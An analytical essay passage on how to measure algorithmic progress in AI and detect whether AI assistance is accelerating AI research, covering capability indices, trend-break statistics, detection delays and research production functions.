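| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280x |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300x |

The gain rises from 14x to 1,300x even though nobody has invented anything since the switch. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4^0.33, or about 1.6x a year. An analyst who divides out the growth in compute records the remaining 1.6x a year as algorithmic progress.

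On a logarithmic scale, the analyst's result is therefore a sum:

measured algorithmic progress = progress from new ideas + (a_new / a_ref − 1) × growth of training compute

Here a_new is the steepness of the curve for current methods and a_ref is that of the reference. Suppose new ideas contribute 2x a year and the second term contributes about 1.6x, so the analyst measures about 3.2x. If the laboratory then increases its training compute 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, while new ideas arrive no faster than before, the second term contributes 2.5x and the analyst measures 5x. This is an acceleration factor of 1.4x, none of it due to AI assistance. Subtracting compute growth removes its direct effect on capability, but not its indirect effect through methods that work better at scale.

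Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A exceeds T, there is too little compute to make full use of the algorithms, and capability is T². An analyst who divides capability by T to estimate algorithmic efficiency then gets T, which is just the amount of training compute.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much the growth of training runs could have contributed to the historical rate of efficiency gains. It uses the first version of the MIT paper, which extrapolated to 2025 and gave a total gain of 21,400x since 2017. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155x, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of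 the smaller gain would still have come from the transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. With fixed compute, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. The 13-month figure may therefore understate what human or AI researchers could achieve without more training compute.

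The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues' sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but it has a constant 2x advantage over ordinary transformers of the same generation, so the yearly gain against them is zero. This limits how much of a recent speed-up the transformer can explain, since last year's models and this year's are both transformers. An analyst who estimates the effect of compute from recent transformers, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the Llama models, has already accounted for how steeply transformers improve with compute. Compute growth can create a false acceleration today only if developers have recently adopted other methods that work better at larger scale.

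Mixture-of-experts models may be one such method. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from these models as a constant 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates 7x at 10^22 operations and the other 20x at 10^20.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, may be another method whose benefit depends on scale. Training has little to strengthen in a model that almost never succeeds, and small models reach a lower ceiling. Forethought thinks the method probably depends strongly on scale, but it found no conclusive evidence and knows of no work that measures the method's compute multiplier at different scales. Epoch AI gives a reason for doubt in its February 2026 essay, which notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without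 much growth in training compute. Better data is a more natural explanation for that improvement.

Scale dependence also makes credit harder to divide. Suppose an AI system discovers a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.5 now and by 3 after training compute has grown. The developer would lose the whole 3x gain without the AI system and half of it without the extra compute. On a logarithmic scale, these two losses add up to more than the total gain, so there is no single correct way to split the credit.

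### Other gains in the residual

Better data may account for more of the historical gain than better model designs. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two and measured their performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a 12x gain over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7x gain. Multiplying these gives 44x, but the newest recipe and data together gained 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. As in the MIT ablations, the separate gains overstate the combined gain.

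These results may not carry over to the frontier. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. Model research also made larger training runs stable, which compute multipliers barely capture.

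AI assistance could plausibly speed up work on data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements were the kind automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and keeping what works. AI systems would contribute more directly by writing training data, which Patel and Han did not test. But a larger data budget could also produce improvements without help from automated researchers.

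Distillation raises measured efficiency partly because analysts usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but leave out the compute the developer used on the larger one. The larger model supplies text rather than doing research. Its contribution depends on the compute used to train it, so the gain could grow even if people did all the research. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled even a frontier model, its reasoning model o3, from the larger GPT-4.5.

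AI assistance is more likely to affect reinforcement learning and other post-training. Developers need many environments, meaning tasks with an automatic way of checking success, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design them. They expect filtering pre-training text to give a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data. An AI-driven speed-up in post-training could therefore last longer. However, Beren Millidge argues that reinforcement learning also began to work because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward at the start. Some of its success is therefore due to earlier pre-training.

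A model can score higher by using more computation when it answers, even if its training compute stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though each answer costs much more. AI assistance need not be the cause, because a developer can often improve results by letting an existing model work for longer. It could contribute indirectly if AI-written code makes each answer cheaper and the developer spends the savings on longer reasoning. Comparing models that use the same computation per answer would remove much of this effect.

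Better use of chips can enter the residual when analysts measure compute by cost or chip time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer that adds chips, sees the share of their capacity in use fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60% with better software. Counting the software as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and all the new chips as compute growth would count the same improvement twice. AI systems could well write such software. Measuring compute by the operations performed in training excludes this gain, and such gains cannot continue indefinitely because no chip can exceed its full capacity.

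The same post gives a rough breakdown of one fall in training cost. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with the recent nanochat software, a fall of about 600x. The author tentatively attributes 6x to cheaper hardware, 5x to learning algorithms, 2.5x to software optimisation and 8x to better data. These factors are guesses chosen to show that the total is plausible, but they illustrate how little of a large gain may come from new learning algorithms.

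Tuning a model to benchmarks can raise its capability score without improving its other abilities as much. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They treat this as weak evidence that developers specialise in different skills. AI assistance could strengthen the effect, because work is easier to automate when a computer can score the result. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI research agents will improve benchmark results while remaining less useful for major breakthroughs. In that case, AI would have caused the index to rise faster, but the rise would overstate the improvement in general capability.

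## Telling a faster trend from ordinary variation

To estimate algorithmic efficiency, an analyst needs each model's training compute, which the leading developers often keep secret. An analyst can build a capability index from only test scores and dates, which outsiders can collect for any public model. Analysts who want to notice an acceleration early therefore plot an index against time and look for a date after which the line is steeper.

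The price of this shortcut is information about the cause. An index rises with training compute, with the computation a model uses for each answer and with a developer's efforts to do well on particular tests, as well as with better algorithms. The index also dilutes a change in algorithmic progress. With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, ECI gains about 16 points a year, at seven points per tripling of effective compute. If algorithmic progress then doubles its pace to 9x a year while training compute keeps to its trend, the index gains about 23 points a year:

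index acceleration = (ln 4 + ln 9) / (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 1.44

So a true doubling of algorithmic progress produces a bend of only 1.44x.

An ECI point may also not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each step, so if they stretch the top of the scale, steady progress will look like an acceleration.

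### From test scores to an acceleration factor

Epoch AI fixes the scale of ECI, its joint estimate of model capability and benchmark difficulty, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept only the models that set a new record when they came out, which left 17, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date:

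index = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time in years, τ is the break date, b is the slope before the break and c is the change in slope. The acceleration factor is (b + c) / b. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. That is a factor of 1.85, though Epoch gives the acceleration as 90% in its headline.

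A broken line can never fit worse than a straight one, because a straight line is just a broken line with c = 0. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the extra flexibility. Epoch used two standard penalties, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

- n is the number of data points.
- RSS is the sum of the squared errors.
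- k is the number of constants that the analyst fits.

A lower value is better. The straight line has two constants and the broken line has four, counting the break date. With 17 points, the two extra constants add 4 to the broken line's AIC and 5.7 to its BIC. Its closer fit lowers both by about 9, so it still scores better, by 5.2 under AIC and 3.4 under BIC. Epoch gives the BIC result as a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data are nearly six times as probable under the broken line as under the straight one.

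That is moderate evidence for a bend, but the evidence for its size is weaker. When Epoch resampled the data, the broken line had the better AIC in about 90% of resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the acceleration factor ran from 1.3x to 3.1x, and the one for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. AIC and BIC also treat the break date as an ordinary parameter. Searching 5,000 dates gives an analyst many chances to find one where noise resembles a bend, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the Bayes factor implies.

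### Straight lines, broken lines and curves

Epoch AI has pointed out that real accelerations may also be gradual rather than sudden, and that gradual ones need other methods to detect. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight possible shapes for the trend.

| Shape | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Progress at a constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
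| Broken line | A straight line with at most one break | A change of pace on one date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
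| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

Epoch used BIC only to decide whether the broken line should have a break. To rank the eight shapes, it tested how well each one predicted data it had not been fitted to. For ECI, Epoch fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the following six months. It then added one model at a time, repeating the test until the data ran out. This penalises flexibility without a formula, because a curve that follows the noise in old data predicts new data badly. Epoch also dropped observations one at a time to see whether the ranking would change.

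Epoch applied this procedure to ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, while separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best on the other three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

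However, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. A quadratic and a hyperbola can match over the past two years but give very different forecasts for the next two. The data therefore show that the pace has been faster since 2023, but not whether it is still rising.

WeirdML V2, the one measure that showed no acceleration, allows a model five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They are also not fully independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks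 depend heavily on the models of their time, so a shared flaw in measurement could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and the time horizon.

### The acceleration of 2024

If the 2024 bend is real, it is a useful test case because AI assistance is unlikely to have caused it. The bend is about as large as the 1.9x that METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026, according to The Indian Express. But in the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, no model released by April 2024 had a time horizon above nine minutes. Systems limited to such short tasks could have written little of the laboratories' code and could not have run research projects. An index can therefore nearly double its pace without AI assistance, so a bend of the same size in 2026 is not, by itself, evidence of it.

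The cause of the acceleration is less certain. Epoch's preferred explanation is the rise of reasoning models, together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that METR's faster trend started around February or March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until September. Several models without this kind of reasoning also lie on the faster trend.

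Part of this mismatch may come from the method. Two lines that must meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the fit starts the steep line early. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September 2024 would move the point where the lines meet five months earlier, to April. But the record also rose quickly before any reasoning model came out. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 six weeks later. Reasoning models probably account for much of the acceleration, but not for its first months.

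### How one model can make a bend

Anthropic had the opposite problem in spring 2026, when almost all the evidence for a bend in the trend came from one model. The system card, or technical report, released with Claude Mythos Preview in April introduced the AECI, which combines about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few tests link the two sets, so AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores.

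The statistical method is otherwise close to Epoch's. Anthropic takes the best setting of each of its models, ignores any model that does not set a company record, and fits a line on each side of a break. Instead of searching for the best date, it placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the resulting slopes, in points a year:

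| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

When Anthropic moved the break to Opus 4.6, the slope after the break more than doubled, while the slope before it hardly changed. Because this break is so late, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it didn't know whether later models would continue the trend, and it credited the gains it could identify to human research.

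Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company fitted a straight line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the trend's error bars.

The choice between these two models decides whether there was a bend. Assume that Opus 4.6 lay exactly on the line when it came out on 5 February. Mythos Preview followed after two months, in which the old trend would have added 2.3 points:

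(2.3 + 5.8) points / 0.167 years ≈ 48 points a year, or 3.6x the old slope

For Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives:

(2.6 + 1.0) points / 0.192 years ≈ 19 points a year, or 1.4x the old slope

Noise can easily produce a 1.4x change over ten weeks. If Anthropic had never disclosed Mythos Preview, its progress that spring would have looked ordinary. But under Anthropic's rule, Opus 4.7 doesn't affect the acceleration factor, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't set a record. The next model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't set one either. In its system card, Anthropic gave it 155.5 points, against 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same tests, and left the factors unchanged. One very high score can therefore create a bend in the trend and then keep later, more ordinary models from correcting it.

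The two system cards also give different slopes, 15.7 and 13.6 points a year, for what appears to be the same period, which may be due to a change of scale. abstatisticalconsulting reports in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that Anthropic at first assigned 130 points to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. Stretching a scale evenly multiplies every slope on it by the same factor, so the ratio between slopes stays the same, but analysts should not mix points from the two cards.

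Several explanations for the high score don't involve faster research. Todd thinks the most likely are chance, Anthropic catching up after lagging on the public index, and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model roughly five times as large. Todd also cites outside estimates that Mythos Preview falls on the post-2024 trend once its score is converted to the public scale. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also attributes the excess to the model's size. If an AECI point is about equal to an ECI point, a training run 2.5 times as large as the trend implied would account for all 5.8 points.

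Only later models can distinguish a one-off gain from a faster trend. Suppose Mythos Preview brought a single gain of 5.8 points, after which Anthropic's records again rose by 13.6 points a year. The average pace in the T years since Opus 4.6 would be:

pace = 13.6 + 5.8 / T

After six months this comes to 25 points a year, an apparent acceleration of 1.9x. The apparent acceleration falls to 1.4x after one year and 1.2x after two. A one-off gain can therefore look like a near-doubling of the trend for half a year. This is why Zvi relied on Anthropic's unreleased models to rule out a one-off gain.

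### How long a real acceleration takes to show

Even when an acceleration is real and lasting, ordinary scatter will hide it at first. A simple example gives an idea of the delay. Assume that:

- the index has risen by 15 points a year for so long that analysts know this slope exactly;
- each score differs from the trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points;
- a new record-setting model appears every two months, starting on the break date;
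- analysts know the break date and fit a separate new line to the models from then on.

The noise assumption is realistic. Epoch's intervals for leading models of late 2025 are mostly six to eight points wide, roughly what a standard deviation of 2 points would give. The standard error of the new slope is:

SE = 2 / √(Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here tᵢ is the date of each model in years and t̄ is the average date. The sum grows with the number of models and the time they span, so the standard error is large at first and then shrinks fast. After four months there are three models, and the standard error is 8.5 points a year. A doubling of the trend would add 15 points a year, or 1.8 standard errors. Two months later the standard error has fallen to 5.4, and the same doubling would be 2.8 standard errors, above the usual threshold of two. An acceleration of 1.3x would add 4.5 points a year and take 14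 months to pass the threshold.

| Months since the break | Doubling, separate line | 1.3x, separate line | Doubling, joined line | 1.3x, joined line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.98 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 14.8 | 4.4 |

The values are the size of the acceleration in standard errors. The last two columns assume that the new line starts exactly where the old one ended, as in Epoch's fit. This assumption shortens detection to four months for a doubling and eight months for a 1.3x increase. However, it would also make a one-off gain like that of Mythos Preview look like a faster pace. To guard against that mistake, an analyst has to let the new line start at its own level and wait longer to detect an acceleration.

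The wait is likely to be longer in practice. After 14 months, the estimated change from a true 1.3x acceleration exceeds two standard errors on average, but analysts would detect it only about two times in three. If they had to estimate the old slope from ten models over 18 months instead of knowing it exactly, the wait would grow to 16 months. Record-setting models on the public frontier are also rarer than the example assumes, with 17 in the four years that Epoch studied. The accelerations in the example are in the index, not in algorithmic progress itself. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed while training compute kept growing at the same rate, the index would grow 1.44x as fast, a change that would take ten months to detect.

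This example measures time from when better models appear, but AI assistance begins to help researchers well before that. Researchers have to use a new assistant, turn its help into tested improvements and include them in a training run. The developer then has to finish the run, score the model and release it. If the research takes two months, training three, and scoring and release two, an assistant introduced in January first affects the public index in August. A doubling would then become detectable about 13 months after the assistant's arrival, and a 1.3x acceleration after about 21 months. These delays are illustrative, but with any plausible values, the evidence would appear long after the assistant did.

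Anthropic made the same point about Mythos Preview. Any AI contribution to the slope leading up to that model came from earlier assistants, and Mythos Preview's own contribution could appear only in its successors. Opus 4.7's ordinary score is not much evidence that Mythos Preview was useless to researchers, because Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help.

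Including scores from unreleased models shortens the delay. The Indian Express reports that METR had access to three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that adding such models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9x, up from 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

They also make consistent dating more important. An analyst who dates recent models by the end of training but older ones by release dates the recent scores too early relative to the older ones. This has the same effect as developers shortening the delay before release. If the two dates are three months apart, a steady trend seems to have accelerated by 1.25x over the latest year.

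### Other choices that move the estimate

The example assumed a known break date, which analysts rarely have. They usually choose one after looking at the curve, often just before a model that scored well, which inflates the slope after the break. A safer date would come from outside the scores, such as the month when a laboratory gave all its staff a new assistant, plus an allowance for the delays. Without such a date, it is better to report a range. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ran from 1.1x to 2.9x across different analysis choices.

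The acceleration factor is a ratio, so it also depends on the baseline. A pace of 30 points a year would be 3.6x Epoch's slope before April 2024, but 1.9x the slope after it. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its baseline starts at about the time the public frontier sped up. Even so, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. The choice of models in the baseline also matters, because one developer can speed up just by catching up with the others. METR's factor drops to 1.4x when it includes every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny.

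Saturated benchmarks make the newest scores the least certain, and any recent bend in the trend depends on those scores. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. With the usual logistic curve, raising a score from 98% to 99% requires about 18 times as large a gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 51%. A few mislabelled questions can therefore shift a top model's estimate a lot, and a handful of hard tests determines most of the rest. Anthropic recalculated its index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got large error bars for Mythos Preview. It considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could emphasise or hide the model's strengths.

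METR's time horizon has a similar ceiling, so it can miss a real acceleration. Using the AECI, abstatisticalconsulting predicted a 40-hour horizon for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16.

Keeping only record-setting models introduces its own bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high by luck. More frequent releases strengthen the effect. With noise of 2 points, the best of three equally capable models scores about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of six about 2.5. If developers went from three such releases to six in the same period, the record would rise by 0.8 points without any improvement in the models. Epoch checked for problems of this kind by repeating its comparison with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with daily values interpolated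 between records, and its broad conclusions held in each case. Anthropic could run the same check on the AECI by including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the fit, which would lower the slope after the break.

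## Separating research labour, research compute and diminishing returns

Even an accurate measurement of a change in a capability index's trend doesn't establish what caused it. Analysts use a production function, a formula that relates an output to its inputs, to estimate how much AI assistance, hiring and research compute each contributed. They adapted it from growth economics, where it describes how researchers add to the stock of ideas.

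### The formula

In its simplest form, the function is:

g = θ × L^a × K^b / A^d

- g is the rate of algorithmic progress on a natural-log scale, so 3x a year is about 1.10.
- L is research labour, meaning the work of human researchers multiplied by the uplift they get from AI.
- K is research compute.
- A is the algorithmic efficiency already reached.
- a and b are the powers of labour and compute. If labour rises by 1%, the rate rises by about a%.
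- d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If efficiency rises by 1%, the rate falls by about d%.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

If a is 0.5, quadrupling labour doubles the rate. Analysts often assume that a and b add up to 1, so that doubling both inputs doubles the rate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also allow for a penalty on parallel work, which reduces the gain from doubling both inputs.

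Because of the last term, progress slows at a laboratory with constant staff and compute. For progress to stay steady, research effort, the combination of labour and compute, must grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency both tripled each year, which makes d equal to 1. If the laboratory then held its staff and compute constant, its efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount every year. It would reach 2.1 times its starting level after one year and 3.2 times after two, instead of 3 and 9 times.

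### When labour and compute substitute poorly

This formula lets extra labour make up for scarce compute without limit. A more general version drops that assumption:

research effort = [(1 − γ) × L^ρ + γ × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here L and K are multiples of their starting levels, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the expression reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form, L^(1−γ) × K^γ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, which Kwa compares to left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine.

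The table shows what happens to the rate of algorithmic progress if labour increases, research compute stays fixed and γ is 0.45.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.7x | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 3.5x | 4.8x |
| 100x | 2.2x | 12.6x | 35x |

The choice of σ matters little if labour increases fourfold, but a great deal if it increases a hundredfold. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise the rate above 2.2x, because researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish.

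In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on speeding up AI progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant cognitive labour would not help enormously. The interviewees run experiments themselves, but these are opinions about a hypothetical future.

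The labour term can also have bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and treats the two as complements. Running more copies of an AI system then helps less and less, until better systems take over some of the human tasks. Kwa's analysis of code counts suggests that this limit is not very tight for programming. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work were 0.3, the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output would mean that AI made coding 114 times faster and that staff spent only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more, but his estimate does not cover research compute.

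### Working backwards from a doubling

The production function can also run in reverse, from an observed acceleration to the uplift it would take. Let algorithmic progress supply a share s of capability growth, with training compute supplying the rest at its old pace. If algorithms improve m times as fast as before, capability growth doubles when:

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

With s at one half, algorithmic progress must run three times as fast. With s at two thirds, it must run 2.5 times as fast. If research compute also keeps to its old trend, labour has to produce the whole increase:

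required uplift = m^(1/a)

| Power of labour, a | Uplift needed if s = 1/2 | Uplift needed if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x |

These figures assume Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.5 and the same weights, no uplift to labour alone could make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. The figures also assume that training compute kept growing at its old pace. That second assumption seems sound for Anthropic, since METR, in a passage Zvi quotes, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

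In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt calculated how much a given productivity uplift would speed up AI progress. He assumed a power of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and credited algorithms with about two thirds of progress. If staff work four times as fast, algorithmic progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15x, and total progress by about 1.75x. Doubling the rate of total progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x. Greenblatt also considers labour powers of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these a fourfold uplift would speed up total progress by 1.3x or 2.1x. Kwa uses Greenblatt's main powers but finds that a doubling takes an uplift of only 3.5x, because he counts only research and not the contribution of training compute.

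Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress would take a far larger uplift from AI assistance, roughly ten times what the company had observed. Staff had reported about 4x, so this would mean about 40x. In the table, only a low power of labour combined with a small share for algorithms gives a number that high. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate and noted that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8x.

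Part of the disagreement may be about what uplift means. Greenblatt means serial acceleration, in which everyone does everything faster, including thinking and meetings. If an employee would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, that is not necessarily a fourfold uplift in this sense, since some of those tasks may have been worth doing only because AI made them quick. Hiring four times as many people would also help less than making the existing staff four times as fast.

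### Why the uplift must keep growing

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the central estimate in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment. She reasoned that doubling total progress would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. If labour and research compute have equal powers, the required labour uplift is the square of this range, or roughly 4x to 9x.

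This is only the uplift needed at the start. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guessed that by November, after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift might be about 10x, though she called the figure very uncertain.

The production function gives an idea of how quickly the requirement grows. Suppose progress used to be steady while research effort tripled every year. Difficulty must then have risen enough each year to absorb a tripling of effort. If algorithms now improve m times as fast, each year's progress absorbs a 3^m-fold increase in effort. Ordinary growth in staff and compute still provides a tripling, and AI has to provide the rest through the labour term:

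yearly growth of the uplift = 3^((m − 1)/a)

With m = 2 and a = 0.5, the uplift has to grow ninefold a year. If it is 4x when the acceleration begins, it has to reach 10x after five months, in line with Cotra's guess, and 36x after a year. With m = 2.5, it starts at 6.3x and has to grow 27-fold in a year, to about 170x. If research effort used to double each year instead of tripling, the uplift in the first case would still have to reach 16x after a year.

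The disputed historical rate of algorithmic progress doesn't affect this result. If efficiency grew 10x a year instead of 3x on the same growth in effort, the difficulty of finding new ideas was rising more slowly, and the two differences cancel. But the required uplift after a full year exceeds even the roughly 12x that Cotra says Anthropic staff informally report with internal models. So if AI assistance explains a doubling now, it probably didn't sustain one by itself for the whole preceding year. Either something else contributed early on, or progress has recently become easier than its past record suggests.

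### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If the required uplift keeps growing, AI systems must improve fast enough to provide it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could do this without growth in outside inputs. They start with Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which researchers add to a stock of ideas and the size of the stock affects how hard it is to add more. They then add the feedback from AI capability to research, then possible bottlenecks such as research compute and data, and finally the revenue that pays for these inputs.

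In the version they calibrate, progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to triple each year, so the return is 1. The last term comes from Epoch AI's data, in which an increase of one in the natural log of efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. The condition therefore holds if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

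The actual effect of each point is the least certain number. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the uplift rose from 1x (no uplift) to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain was ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. The loop would then have 56% of the strength it needs.

Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is probably too high and that research as a whole gains less than human labour does. With Greenblatt's power of 0.55, the gain in research effort drops to about 5% per point and the loop's strength drops to 0.31. But the return to research could be higher than 1. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return would be 2.1, and the loop's strength would be 1.2 with the 9% figure or 0.65 with the 5% figure. The conclusion of "not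 yet" therefore holds for some reasonable inputs but not all.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the uplift rose from 2x to 4x over the last four points, each of those points added 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also describe a way to estimate the effect of capability from spending. If the work AI does grows with both its capability and the compute used to run it, then under their assumptions:

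effect of capability on research effort = γ_C × share of research spending that goes on running AI

γ_C is the value of better AI relative to more AI. An older study of the trade-off between training and running models implies a value of 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. To pass the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI if γ_C is 0.3, and all of it if γ_C is 0.15. No laboratory has published this share, but half would be a lot.

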